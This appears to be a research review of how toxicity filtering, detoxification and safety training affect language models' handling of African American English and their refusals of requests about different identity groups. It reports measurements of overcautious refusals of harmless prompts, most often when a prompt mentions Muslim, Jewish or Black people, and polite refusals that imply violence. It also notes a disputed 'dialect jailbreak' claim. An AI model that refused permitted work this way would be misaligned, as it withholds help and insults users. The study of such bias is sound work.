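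This is direct evidence that filtering for toxicity can create a gap in a language model. Its main weakness is that the filters were extremely strict. Welbl and colleagues note that a threshold of 0.7 to 0.9 is advisable for content moderation, far above what they used. The strictest filter also substantially reduced the model's general ability. Its accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 50 to 35 percent, below the 42 percent of an unfiltered model less than a third its size. Without a comparison model trained on a random 22 percent of C4, it is hard to tell how much of the damage came from losing toxic-looking text in particular and how much from having less text.

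Human raters found the filtered models' text about as grammatical and comprehensible as before, so higher loss does not always make a model's writing noticeably worse. Filtering also made continuations of tweets in African American English (AAE) less toxic, lowering raters' average toxicity score from 0.11 to 0.02. This improvement was at least as large as the one for white-aligned tweets, though each figure comes from only 100 samples.

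Milder filters probably do less damage. Longpre and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on C4 without its blocklist, using Perspective to filter the text at several thresholds, and tested them on about 30 sets of questions. A threshold of 0.95 removed 2 percent of the data and left average performance almost unchanged (up 0.2 percent), while a threshold of 0.3 removed 39 percent and lowered average performance by 2.7 percent. Filtered models also became worse at recognising toxic language, so they might make more mistakes if later used for moderation. Longpre and colleagues broke their results down by subject, such as biomedicine or books, but not by demographic group or dialect.

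### Newer filters and newer models

Recent research on filtering, including *Deep Ignorance*, is mostly about dangerous knowledge rather than offensive language. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. On medical text, their largest filtered models did about as well as unfiltered models trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing nearly all the text on a subject can destroy a model's ability in it, but that is a far larger share than the 8 percent removed in the example above or the 42 percent removed in C4.

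Rathi and Radford also found that filtering individual tokens did less harm to other abilities than discarding whole documents. This could be a big improvement for a group whose pages often contain a banned word, because the model would still learn from the rest of each page. But if the filter wrongly treats the word "gay" as a sign of harm, the model would fail to learn about that word. The main results of this research concern subject areas rather than groups of people. No well-known test from 2025 or 2026 repeats the DeepMind comparison on a current model.

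Current models still have trouble with AAE. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, gave recent models, including GPT-5.5, the same reasoning problems in standard American English and in AAE, and every model family did worse on the AAE versions. Yang also calculated how training on different texts would change the weights of nine open models. The two versions of a problem would change the weights in less similar directions than two unrelated documents in standard English would.

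If models learn little about AAE from standard English, other text can't easily make up for missing AAE pages. However, the difference in direction might come largely from spelling and common words rather than anything that affects reasoning. Yang found signs of unequal treatment at every stage from tokenization to post-training, but did not vary the filters, so these results don't show how much of the gap filtering caused.

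## Did detoxified language models get worse at African American English?

Detoxification takes less compute to test than data filtering because it usually starts from a finished model. Researchers can measure how well that model handles harmless text, detoxify it and measure again. Xu and colleagues did this with a mid-sized version of GPT-2. Every technique they tried reduced the model's performance more on African American English (AAE) than on white-aligned English.

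### Perplexity

Their main measure was perplexity. A language model reads a text one token at a time and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Perplexity summarises the probabilities it gave to the tokens that did come next:

perplexity = exp( −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n )

Here n is the number of tokens, p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token, and so on. Suppose the model gave the three tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The model's perplexity on that text is 4, the same as if it had been guessing among four equally likely tokens each time. If detoxification halves all three probabilities, perplexity doubles to 8.

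Halving the probability a model assigns to each token doubles its perplexity, whatever the starting value. Researchers can therefore compare by what factor perplexity rose on two kinds of text, without counting any gap that existed before detoxification.

### Four ways to detoxify GPT-2

All four techniques used Civil Comments, a public collection of online comments that people had labelled as toxic or nontoxic. Xu and colleagues left out the comments the labellers disagreed on most.

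In domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT), developers continue training the model only on nontoxic comments. Neural networks tend to lose old abilities when they train on new material, and DAPT uses this tendency to make the model forget toxic language.

PPLM (plug and play language models) alters GPT-2's hidden state, a list of numbers from which the model calculates the probabilities of the next token. The researchers first train a small classifier to predict toxicity from the hidden state. While the model is writing, PPLM finds the small change to the hidden state that would most reduce the predicted toxicity and makes that change. After PPLM repeats this several times, the model chooses its next token from the altered state.

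GeDi uses a second, smaller language model to estimate how likely the text is to stay nontoxic with each candidate token. It then adjusts GPT-2's probabilities:

new probability ∝ GPT-2's probability × (chance that the text is nontoxic)^ω

The exponent ω sets how strongly the second model's estimates affect word choice. Suppose the second model estimates a 90 percent chance that the text is nontoxic with "isn't" and a 20 percent chance with "ain't". With ω at 0, the estimates have no effect. With ω at 1, "isn't" becomes 4.5 times as likely relative to "ain't". With ω at 30, the factor is about 40 billion billion, and the language model will practically never write "ain't".

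Output filtering uses PPLM's toxicity classifier to pick the least toxic of ten continuations. It doesn't change the probabilities of individual tokens, so Xu and colleagues reported no perplexity for it and evaluated only its output.

### The rise in perplexity

To compare dialects, the researchers paired AAE tweets with crowd workers' rewrites in white-aligned English, so both versions had the same meaning. They also collected 1,000 tweets containing words such as "gay", "Muslim" or "Mexican". They used Perspective to separate toxic tweets from nontoxic ones.

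The detoxification methods DAPT, PPLM and GeDi all sharply raised perplexity on toxic tweets, as intended. Higher perplexity means that a model assigns the text a lower probability. The methods also raised perplexity on harmless tweets, and the rise was larger for tweets in African American English (AAE) and tweets with identity words. Under PPLM, perplexity rose to 2.1 times its earlier value on harmless white-aligned tweets and 4.3 times on harmless tweets with identity words.

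Stronger detoxification widened the gap. As Xu and colleagues increased ω, the ratio of perplexity on AAE to perplexity on white-aligned English grew from about three before detoxification to almost 400.

The figure of 400 comes from the extreme end of the range. For their main comparison, the researchers set ω to only 0.3, because GeDi's default of 30 made perplexity nearly infinite. Yet GeDi's designers chose 30 for producing text, so a huge perplexity does not necessarily mean that a model can no longer write.

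### Judgements of the writing

Xu and colleagues therefore also asked people to compare the models' writing. They gave the models the first half of each of 50 tweets per dialect and had them add 30 tokens. Crowd workers saw each prompt with two continuations, one from the original GPT-2 and one from a detoxified version. They chose which was less toxic, which was more fluent, which followed better from the prompt (topicality) and which was closer to the prompt in style. Three workers judged each example.

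The detoxified models' text was less toxic but usually worse. More than 80 percent of annotators found GeDi less topical than the original model, and every technique except DAPT did worse than the original on fluency. All three measures of quality were worse when the prompt was in AAE, especially topicality. Annotators preferred GeDi's continuations for topicality only half as often after AAE prompts as after white-aligned ones. One prompt was about confronting a man who had disrespected a woman. GeDi continued the white-aligned version with "so I said that she shouldn't wear" and the AAE version with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u".

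The workers compared each detoxified model with the original on the same prompt, so GPT-2's existing weakness in AAE can't explain the difference. But dialect may not explain all of it. Some of the prompts were toxic, and a detoxified model may change the subject after a toxic prompt because its developers wanted it to. The rewriting also removed some offensive words. In the example above, the AAE version contains a form of a racial slur where the white-aligned version has "guy", so GeDi may have been reacting to that word rather than to the grammar.

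### A second test, and a misleading score

Welbl and colleagues found the same pattern in the filtering experiment described earlier. They also checked whether filtering had made the model's output equally safe in both dialects by prompting it with tweets and measuring the toxicity of the continuations with Perspective and human raters.

| | AAE prompts | White-aligned prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective: chance of at least one toxic continuation, before filtering | 72% | 59% |
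| The same, after filtering | 22% | 14% |
| Human raters: average toxicity, before filtering | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| The same, after filtering | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Perspective scored the model's output as more toxic after AAE prompts, both before and after filtering. Human raters found almost no difference between the dialects. Their ratings have standard errors of 0.02 to 0.04, so the raters could have missed a modest gap, but their ratings don't support the large gap in Perspective's scores.

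A developer who relied on the automatic score would conclude that the model needed more detoxification for AAE, which would probably widen the gap in ability. The same could happen with identity words. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1 percent of the unfiltered model's continuations that Perspective scored above 0.5, and in 30.2 percent of the most heavily filtered model's. When one of the researchers read 50 continuations as a rough check, about a third seemed to be false alarms, another third were unclear and the rest were toxic.

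The raters saw little change in text quality, whether the researchers used filtered models or PPLM. These ratings may differ from the crowd workers' judgment of GPT-2 because the prompts came from ordinary web text rather than AAE. The researchers had also removed PPLM's most repetitive output before the rating.

### Weaknesses of the 2021 evidence

The two studies found an effect in the same direction, but neither gives a reliable estimate of its size. They tested GPT-2 medium, which has about 350 million parameters, and a DeepMind model with 1.4 billion. Both models are tiny by current standards, and neither was a chat model.

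The training data is a more serious problem for the GPT-2 experiment. The labelled comments came from discussion sites and the test text came from Twitter, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that part of the rise in perplexity probably reflects this mismatch. If the comments were mostly in standard English, training on them could hurt AAE more than white-aligned English even if nobody had removed the toxic ones. To rule this out for DAPT, they would have had to train another copy of GPT-2 on randomly selected comments. They attributed the gap to biased labels because earlier studies had found such bias, but they didn't repeat the experiment with better labels.

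They also chose their "nontoxic" tweets with Perspective, which tends to give AAE higher toxicity scores. This probably made the gap look smaller than it was, because the test left out harmless AAE tweets that Perspective wrongly scored as toxic, and a detoxified model would be most likely to handle those badly. Some toxic tweets may also have passed the filter, which would have the opposite effect.

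Finally, perplexity is an imperfect guide to how useful a model is. It can overstate damage, as GeDi's default setting suggests, but Welbl and colleagues proved that it can also understate it. Suppose a filter accepts a disfavoured text only with probability ε. It then reduces the probability of that whole text by a factor of at most 1/ε. Spread over the n tokens of the text, the rise in loss per token can be no more than:

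−ln(ε) / n

If a filter accepts only one in 100 million of a model's texts about female actors, and each text is 100 tokens long, loss per token on those texts rises by at most 0.18 and perplexity by at most 20 percent. The filter could therefore block almost everything the model wrote about female actors while barely affecting its perplexity on text about them. This means that a small gap in perplexity is not evidence of fairness, although a large gap is evidence of bias.

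### Detoxification since 2021

Nobody seems to have repeated the GPT-2 experiment on a model from 2025 or 2026. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) still warns that detoxification can misclassify dialect and suppress legitimate speech about identity, but it reviews earlier research and adds no new measurements.

Papers on new detoxification techniques mostly measure lost ability as an average over all kinds of text. *UniDetox* (2025) reports toxicity, perplexity, variety of wording and accuracy on a general-knowledge test. Its results show that applying figures from GPT-2 to other models is risky. With the same settings, an existing technique called task arithmetic produced text with a perplexity of 276 on one model and 26 on another. *CausalDetox* (2026) steers selected parts of a model's internal activity, and perplexity stayed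 stable unless the steering was aggressive. Milder detoxification may also do less damage to a model's performance on AAE, but an overall average can't show this.

*Breaking mBad! Supervised Fine-tuning for Cross-Lingual Detoxification* (2025) found that detoxification's effect on perplexity for neutral text varied widely between languages, so the effect could plausibly vary between dialects too.

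Current models predict African American English (AAE) less well than standard English. Yang found that nine base models, which have had no chat or safety training, had an average loss 0.56 higher on reasoning problems in AAE than on the same problems in standard English, making their perplexity about 1.75 times as high. Refusal training can't have caused that gap, though filtering of the training data may have contributed.

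*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* reports the perplexities of six chat-trained models on AAE tweets and on standard English versions of the same tweets.

| Model | AAE | Standard English | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (32-billion-parameter version) | 142.8 | 28.1 | 5.1 |
| Phi-4 | 123.9 | 26.7 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.7 | 15.5 | 4.4 |
| Phi-3 | 85.8 | 20.6 | 4.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 82.8 | 23.3 | 3.6 |
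| Gemma 3 | 133.4 | 56.3 | 2.4 |

These ratios are close to the factor of three for GPT-2 before detoxification and far below 400. The comparison is rough, partly because another language model wrote the standard English versions, which may have made them unusually easy to predict. It is also impossible to tell how much chat training added to the gap without the same figures for each model before that training.

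The same study used a technique related to PPLM to improve models' performance on AAE. Shifting the models' hidden states towards AAE lowered perplexity on the dialect by 3.5 to 13.3 percent. Perplexity on standard English rose by less than 5 percent for five of the models and by 19 percent for Phi-3. Steering a model's hidden states can therefore help or hurt a dialect, depending on the direction.

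### Preference training

Developers now use preference training for much of what detoxification used to do. They often begin by training a reward model to score possible replies for qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and then train the chat model to produce replies that score well. If the reward model scores a dialect inaccurately, the chat model could learn those errors, just as GPT-2 did from biased toxicity labels.

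In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply. When they used grammar and spelling rules to translate the prompts and replies into AAE, the models scored the better reply higher about 4 percentage points less often on average. For a prompt requesting a partner's iPhone PIN, one reward model scored the refusal higher in standard English but scored the reply that gave the PIN higher in AAE. Errors like this could make a chat model less useful and less safe for AAE speakers.

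The reward models also scored translated AAE replies below their standard English originals, but results on AAE written by people were mixed. Yang also found no consistent penalty for AAE. Most of the ten reward models in that study treated the dialects differently. On average, they favoured standard English on algorithm problems and AAE on logic and planning, but the effects were small.

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) compared models before and after chat training in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*. The models had to guess a secret word from transcripts of a game played by American, Indian and Nigerian speakers of English. Before chat training, the models were about equally bad at this for all three groups. In one case, training on example conversations raised accuracy by 29 percentage points for American English, 20 for Nigerian and 15 for Indian. Gaps between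 dialects reached 17.1 points, although every group had gained. Most of the change came before preference training began. The study did not test AAE.

*Answering in the User's Variety* (Kou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tracked ten families of open models through each stage of training and included African American English (AAE). After preference training, one 7-billion-parameter model used almost no AAE features when replying to users who wrote in the dialect. When asked to use AAE, it produced those features at 57 percent of the rate found in authentic text. The model therefore kept much of its ability to write AAE, though the experiment doesn't show how much it had before preference training.

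Preference training also pushed all ten model families towards matching a user's British or Australian spelling rather than a user's AAE or Singlish (colloquial Singapore English). The average difference was small, at about 0.02 in loss per token, whereas PPLM's effect on GPT-2 differed by about 0.7 between white-aligned tweets and tweets with identity words. Kou and colleagues caution that they were comparing spelling with grammar and vocabulary, so the dialects' social standing may not explain the difference.

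None of this training aimed only to remove harm. *Aligning to What?* (Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues, 2025) came closer by training Llama 3 8B on human preferences for helpful and harmless replies. Three training methods barely changed the personality traits the model associated with AAE speakers. But these tests measure prejudice, and a model could get worse at the dialect while its prejudice stayed the same.

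*Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) compared the standard, safeguarded version of Llama 3.1 8B with an "uncensored" version on prompts in AAE. The uncensored version was about 1 percent less accurate, so there was no sign that the safeguards had made the model worse at reasoning in AAE. Its explanations also scored 11 percent higher for ease of reading, which the paper interprets as a stronger tendency to simplify answers for AAE speakers. However, the comparison covered only AAE prompts, so the uncensored version may have simplified its answers for everyone. People also usually make uncensored models by training the safeguarded version further, so this one may differ from the model that existed before safety training.

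## Do chat models refuse harmless requests about some groups more often?

Refusals are easier to count than losses of fluency, and users notice them at once. Since 2024, several studies have tested whether chat models refuse harmless requests more often when a request mentions a certain group, contains a name associated with it or comes from someone who claims to belong to it. Some models, most of them older, refused far more often for some groups than for others. Other models refused so rarely that any gap between groups had to be small.

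### How harmless words come to trigger refusals

Refusal training rewards a model for declining harmful requests but doesn't identify which part of a request was harmful, so the model has to infer this from the examples. Because the word "kill" appears in many requests for help with violence, a model may learn to refuse any request that contains it, including "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which gives this example, explains that stronger training against harmful prompts can make a model refuse more harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

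*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) looked for the cause in the training data. It removed the harmful wording from harmful training requests, which left harmless ones, such as a question about how to retrieve documents from an office filing cabinet "legally and securely". After safety training, a version of Llama 3 tended to refuse these leftovers. The closer another harmless request was to the leftovers in the model's hidden state, the more likely the model was to refuse it.

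Words for groups can become triggers in the same way. If most of the training requests that mention Muslims are hostile, a chat model can learn to associate the word "Muslim" with refusal and refuse harmless requests that contain it. Dixon and colleagues found the same kind of sampling bias in toxicity classifiers, where it raised the toxicity scores of harmless comments.

### Identity words in preference data

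Developers seldom publish the data they use for refusal training, but Anthropic released its Helpful and Harmless dataset in 2022. Other developers have used it to train more than 200 models. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited the dataset in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*.

The dataset has two parts. For the helpfulness part, about 73 percent of the data, crowd workers asked a model for advice and chose the more helpful of two replies. For the harmlessness part, they tried to provoke harmful replies and marked the more harmful of the two. Anthropic gave them no definition of harm. Their prompts ranged from questions about violent crime to one asking what the model would write if it were eating alphabet soup.

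Words such as "old", "young" and "American" are more common in the helpfulness part of the training data, while "Muslim" and "Jewish" are more common in the harmlessness part. When a model is trained on both parts, the mentions of Muslims and Jews it is trained on therefore come disproportionately from conversations in which people were trying to elicit harmful responses.

The auditors also read about 4,200 of the replies that workers had preferred as less harmful. Only 11.8 percent declined the request or explained what was wrong with it. Another 44.5 percent were failures, such as nonsense or a repetition of the question. The remaining 43.7 percent were harmful, and workers had chosen them only because the alternative was worse.

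To find out what a model learns from this data, the auditors took GPT-2 large, Pythia and OPT, three older models with no previous safety training, and trained each on three versions of the dataset. The first contained only the helpfulness part, the second was the full dataset, and the third left out every conversation whose prompt contained any of 50 identity words. They then tested the models on XSTest, a set of unsafe prompts and safe prompts that resemble them.

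| Model | Training data | Safe prompts refused | Unsafe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Helpfulness part only | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| | Full dataset | 33.7% | 61.2% |
| | Without identity words | 23.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia | Helpfulness part only | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| | Full dataset | 16.0% | 44.2% |
| | Without identity words | 17.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT | Helpfulness part only | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| | Full dataset | 26.0% | 62.5% |
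| | Without identity words | 21.4% | 59.3% |

A second test used XSTest's 50 prompts about discrimination, with each of the 50 identity words swapped in. The GPT-2 model trained on the full dataset refused 92 percent of the safe prompts containing "African American" and 88 percent of those containing "Hispanic", compared with 30 percent for "young" and 20 percent for "older".

This is one of the most direct measurements of a refusal gap caused by training. When the same model was trained only on the helpfulness data, it refused almost nothing on the general test, so the harmlessness data probably caused nearly all of the 72-point difference in refusals between "African American" and "older".

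The exact size of the gap is less meaningful. All the prompts were about discrimination, so the model might have refused questions about African American cooking much less often. The auditors also counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which could include the trained models' frequent apologies for not understanding the question. The models may have learned to do this from the failed replies that workers had preferred.

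It is less clear how much of the gap came from the imbalance in identity words. Removing conversations with those words made GPT-2 refuse fewer safe prompts for almost every group tested, which suggests the imbalance mattered. But GPT-2 also refused fewer unsafe prompts, and the margin between its two refusal rates barely changed (27.5 points before and 26 after), so it became more permissive without getting better at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones. OPT's margin rose by about one point and Pythia's fell by six. The auditors didn't train a comparison model after removing the same number of conversations at random, so part of the change may come from having less data.

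### Names in Llama 2

Meta released Llama 2-Chat in 2023 after much more extensive safety training. Meta reported that the model produced no toxic text when tested with ToxiGen, a large collection of hateful and harmless statements that a language model wrote about minority groups. Chehbouni and colleagues, whose study included the aeroplane example, tested whether the stereotypes in ToxiGen still affected the model's behaviour.

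The researchers identified the stereotype behind each hateful example and wrote a neutral sentence on the same theme. A statement linking Arabs to terrorism on planes became "[NAME] got into the plane to". Other sentences were about which party someone supports or what they have signed their children up to do. Only the name hinted at a group, and the sentences contained no identity words because earlier research had shown that Llama 2 reacts strongly to certain keywords.

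The researchers covered ten of ToxiGen's groups and added white Americans for comparison. They left out gay, transgender and disabled people because names don't identify these groups. They used Llama 2 itself to generate lists of common and uncommon names for each group. For Black and Native American people, they chose stereotypical names because the most common ones are often the same as those of white Americans.

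Three sizes of Llama 2-Chat and the older Llama 1 each completed all 1,792 prompts three times, producing 21,504 outputs. Two researchers read and labelled each output by hand, and a third settled any disagreement.

| Label | Meaning | Llama 1 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Completes the sentence without toxicity | 91% | 74% | 75% | 55% |
| Partial answer | Relevant, but does not complete it | 0% | 2% | 4% | 1% |
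| Failure to answer | Nonsense or a misunderstanding | 3% | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| Refusal | Declines for safety reasons | 0% | 19% | 17% | 35% |
| Harmful refusal | Declines and gives a harmful explanation | 0% | 3% | 3% | 9% |
| Harmful answer | Completes it with a harmful association | 6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Muslim names drew the most refusals in every version of Llama 2, and white names drew the fewest.

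| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muslim names: refusal | 22% | 27% | 40% |
| Muslim names: harmful refusal | 9% | 2% | 10% |
| White names: refusal | 2% | 4% | 26% |
| White names: harmful refusal | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Gap, both kinds of refusal | 29 points | 25 points | 18 points |

The 70B model refused half of the prompts with Muslim names, more than either smaller model did. The gap is still smallest in this model, but only because it also refused almost a third of the prompts with white names. The models also refused many prompts with names associated with Black, Chinese and other Asian people, from about 7 percent in the 7B model to 40 percent in the 70B model. They refused few prompts with Jewish names, but the researchers suspect that their sentences covered too few stereotypes about Jews for this to be reassuring.

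Refusal rates varied between names within the same group. The models refused more often for Mohammed, Khadija and Fatima than for Shaheen and Jafar, and more often for DeAngelo than for Mukasa. An average for "Muslim names" therefore depends on which names the researchers picked, and a person with a Muslim name could be refused much more or less often than that average.

The label "harmful refusal" covers replies like one from the 70B model. Given a prompt in which Mohammed had just signed up their kids for something, the model refused to suggest "activities that may promote harmful or violent behavior". When the name was John, it suggested an art class. The refusal is polite and warns against violence, but the prompts differed only in the name, and neither mentioned violence.

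A toxicity classifier cannot detect this kind of insult because it scores only the reply, while the harm lies in how the reply relates to the prompt, or in how the replies to Mohammed and John differ. The researchers trained the same type of classifier that Meta had used, ran it on their outputs, and found that it rated none of them as toxic. Meta's zero on its own toxicity test therefore does not rule out many replies of this kind. By the researchers' labels, the 70B model gave harmful responses of one sort or the other 9 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for Llama 1.

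The gap in refusals first appeared in Llama 2, since Llama 1 refused nobody, but safety training may not be the only cause. Llama 1 is not a chat model, and the researchers gave it only the start of a sentence, while they also told Llama 2 to fill in a blank. The Helpful and Harmless experiment avoids this problem by training the same model with and without the harmlessness data, though it used much weaker models. The two studies' results agree, which makes safety training a more likely cause than either result would alone.

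The percentages don't estimate how often Llama 2 refused Muslim users in everyday use, because the researchers built every prompt around a stereotype to provoke this behaviour. They also did the annotation themselves and could see the name in each prompt when deciding whether a refusal was harmful.

### Refusals in 21 open models

*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* tested a much larger set of models in 2026. It ran 21 open models on four public tests and collected more than seven million replies, which two other language models then sorted into refusals, safe answers and harmful answers. One test, OR-Bench, contains about 80,000 harmless prompts that look risky and 655 that really are harmful. These are some of the results:

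| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts given a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Across all the models, the rate at which they refused harmless prompts was unrelated to the rate at which they complied with harmful ones (correlation −0.03). Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both measures, so developers can build a model that rarely gives harmful answers without making it refuse harmless requests as often as Llama does.

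The correlation is across models from different developers, who used different data and methods, so it does not mean that any particular model can avoid the trade-off. Within a single model, more safety training can still raise both refusal rates, as it did for GPT-2, Pythia and OPT.

The audit used ToxiGen to compare groups. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.61 percent of the benign items overall, but 16.32 percent of those about Jewish people and 11.52 percent of those about Latinos, the two highest rates for any group. Because these figures cover only benign items, they don't depend on how much hateful text about each group the collection contains. The two judging models also agreed closely on what counted as a refusal, with the second putting the overall rate at 8.71 percent.

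The harm from these refusals is harder to judge because many ToxiGen items are statements, not requests. In one, the writer expresses love for the Jewish people and pride in being Jewish. Llama-3-8B, an earlier model, replied that it could not provide a response that people might perceive as discriminatory. The reply withheld no help, but it linked an expression of Jewish pride to possible discrimination, much as Llama 2 brought up violence when it refused prompts about Mohammed.

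Llama-3.1-8B refused only 0.5 percent of the prompts in another of the tests, BOLD, which consists of the openings of Wikipedia sentences about people and groups. The 16 percent figure comes from short machine-written statements in a collection about hatred, so the rate would probably be much lower for ordinary questions about Jewish history or holidays.

Refusal rates varied widely within the Llama family, although the audit describes refusal habits as stable within each model family. Llama-2-7B refused 6.6 percent of benign ToxiGen items, Llama-3-8B 17.1 percent, Llama-3.1-8B 8.6 percent and the much larger Llama-3.3-70B 2.0 percent. A gap between groups measured in one release may be much smaller or larger in the next.

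### Unequal protection from abuse

A lower refusal rate can be worse for a group, since refusing to list insults about Canadians, for example, protects Canadians. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (Khorramrouz and Levy, 2025) tested requests of this kind on GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers turned abusive requests from the WildGuardMix dataset into 800 templates. One was a request for a blog post arguing that a certain group does not deserve good schools or healthcare. They inserted each of 41 groups into every template, which produced 32,800 prompts.

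The models did not protect everyone equally.

| | Refused most often | Refused least often |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | Jews, Muslims | Taoists |
| Nationality | Mexicans | Americans, Canadians, French |
| Gender | Transgender men and women | Men, women |

Among sexual orientations, the models refused least often to write abuse about heterosexuals. GPT-4o was the only exception to the overall pattern. It showed no significant difference between genders, but it did treat religions, nationalities and sexual orientations differently. The refusal rate for prompts about Mexican men typically fell between the rates for Mexicans and for men. When a prompt added a transgender identity to a nationality or religion that models seldom protected, the refusal rate often rose substantially.

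Khorramrouz and Levy also tested Gemini with its adjustable safety filter off and with it set to block only high-risk content. The mix of refusals and compliant answers hardly changed. The unequal treatment therefore probably came from the model's own training, or from a layer that users cannot adjust.

The automatic labels matched those of human annotators on outright refusals but often failed to distinguish full compliance from answers that added a disclaimer, so the results are less reliable on that distinction. Khorramrouz and Levy also ran each prompt only once.

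The groups rank similarly in how often models refuse abusive prompts and harmless prompts about them. Muslims had the highest refusal rates in the Llama 2 study, and Jewish people had the highest in Llama-3.1-8B. Both patterns could arise if a model has learned to treat the mention of certain groups as a sign of danger, which would make it refuse both abusive and harmless requests about them more often.

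Suppose a model behaves as follows:

| | Harmless requests refused | Abusive requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| About group A | 2% | 80% |
| About group B | 15% | 97% |

The model refuses more harmless requests about group B than about group A, but it also writes less abuse about B. If a developer made the model less cautious about B until the rates of harmless refusals matched, it might also write as much abuse about B as it does about A. To reduce harmless refusals without increasing abuse, the developer has to teach the model to distinguish abuse about B from ordinary talk about B. A test that reports only harmless refusals or only abuse cannot show whether the model has learned this.

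A model that refuses many harmless items about a group does not necessarily have the lowest rate of harmful answers about that group. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, Llama-3.1-8B refused benign items about Jewish people more often than those about any other group. Yet it responded harmfully to 0.19 percent of hateful ToxiGen items about Jewish people, compared with 0.04 percent of those about Muslims. This difference is too small to matter much in practice, since the percentages amount to roughly 19 and 4 replies.

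The audit's main claim about protection is that models protect prominent racial and religious groups well from abuse but protect disabled people much less. Its results support this mostly for one model, the Indian model Airavata-7B, which gave harmful replies to 8.99 percent of the hateful items about people with mental disabilities and to between 2.58 and 5.66 percent of those about other groups. In most of the other models, people with disabilities fared no worse than other groups. DeepSeek-R1-7B, for example, gave harmful replies to 0.05 percent of the items about mental disability, its lowest rate, and to 0.59 percent of those about Jewish people.

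Judgements of harmful answers are also much less reliable than counts of refusals. One of the two judging models classified 0.11 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to the hateful items as harmful, and the other classified 1.12 percent as harmful. Their classifications differed mostly on replies that gave partial help or included a disclaimer. Differences of a tenth of a percentage point between groups are well within that uncertainty.

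### Saying who you are

All the tests so far varied the person or group the text was about. A model may also treat users differently because of who they are. In an earlier study, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B gave less accurate answers and withheld information more often when a short biography described the user as having poor English, little education or a foreign background.

In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) tested whether a model reacts to a user's stated identity or to the way the user writes. They asked Google's Gemma-3-12B and Alibaba's Qwen-3-VL-8B to complete about 2,200 openings of Wikipedia sentences on gender, race, religion and politics, using one sentence for each.

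In some versions, the prompt began with a biography such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive". In others, the user gave no biography but wrote the instruction in AAE ("Yo, I'ma need some help wif this") or in Singlish. The sentence to complete was always in standard English. Qwen never refused. Gemma's results were as follows:

| | Identity stated in a biography | No biography, only the wording differs |
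|---|---|---|
| Black / AAE | 28.9% | 5.4% |
| White / standard English | 20.7% | 4.5% |
| Singaporean / Singlish | 18.8% | 0.8% |

Singlish was the only dialect that produced clearly fewer refusals than standard English. Gemma failed to answer 5.4 percent of the prompts with an AAE instruction and 4.5 percent of those with a plain standard English one. Adding a biography raised the rate, whatever the user's race. Haq and Saldías describe the low rates in the right-hand column as a "dialect jailbreak", meaning that dialect gets past the model's safety training, but the table doesn't support this description for AAE.

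Much of the effect comes from the biography itself, which raised the rate at which Gemma failed to answer by 16 points even for users who said they were white. These prompts also mentioned a job and asked for help, which may have made Gemma treat them as the start of a conversation. One reply to a Black user ended by wishing him luck with his sales work. Gemma still failed to answer Black users 8 points more often than white users, although the prompts differed by only one word.

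Of these 1,743 failures, 1,705 were evasions, such as a request for the full prompt, and only 38 were statements that the model could not or would not help. White users who stated their race received the most outright refusals, with 15. Haq and Saldías count the evasions because the user still doesn't get an answer, and Gemma completed many of the same sentences for other users. But asking for the rest of an unfinished sentence is not obviously a safety behaviour. The study did not test Gemma before its safety training, so it cannot show that removing harmful content caused the difference.

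Instructions in African American English (AAE) also led to more negative completions than those in standard English, but only by 0.006 on an automatic score from 0 to 1. Haq and Saldías wrote the AAE instructions with help from a language model and did not ask native speakers to check them. The results therefore concern a few conspicuous features of the dialect and may not apply to how people actually write to a chatbot.

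### Newer models

The best recent evidence comes from *Framing the Narrative*, a study of political opinions by Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026). They asked models questions from national election surveys and added a biography of the user. The 2,700 user profiles varied by political views, race, gender, age and level of education. Five models refused at least 1 percent of the questions.

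| Model | Overall refusal rate | Race refused most often |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7% | Indigenous (43%) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 17.9% | White (22.0%) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7.8% | White (11.9%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 5.4% | Less than 5 points between races |
| GPT-6 Luna | 2.4% | Less than 5 points between races |

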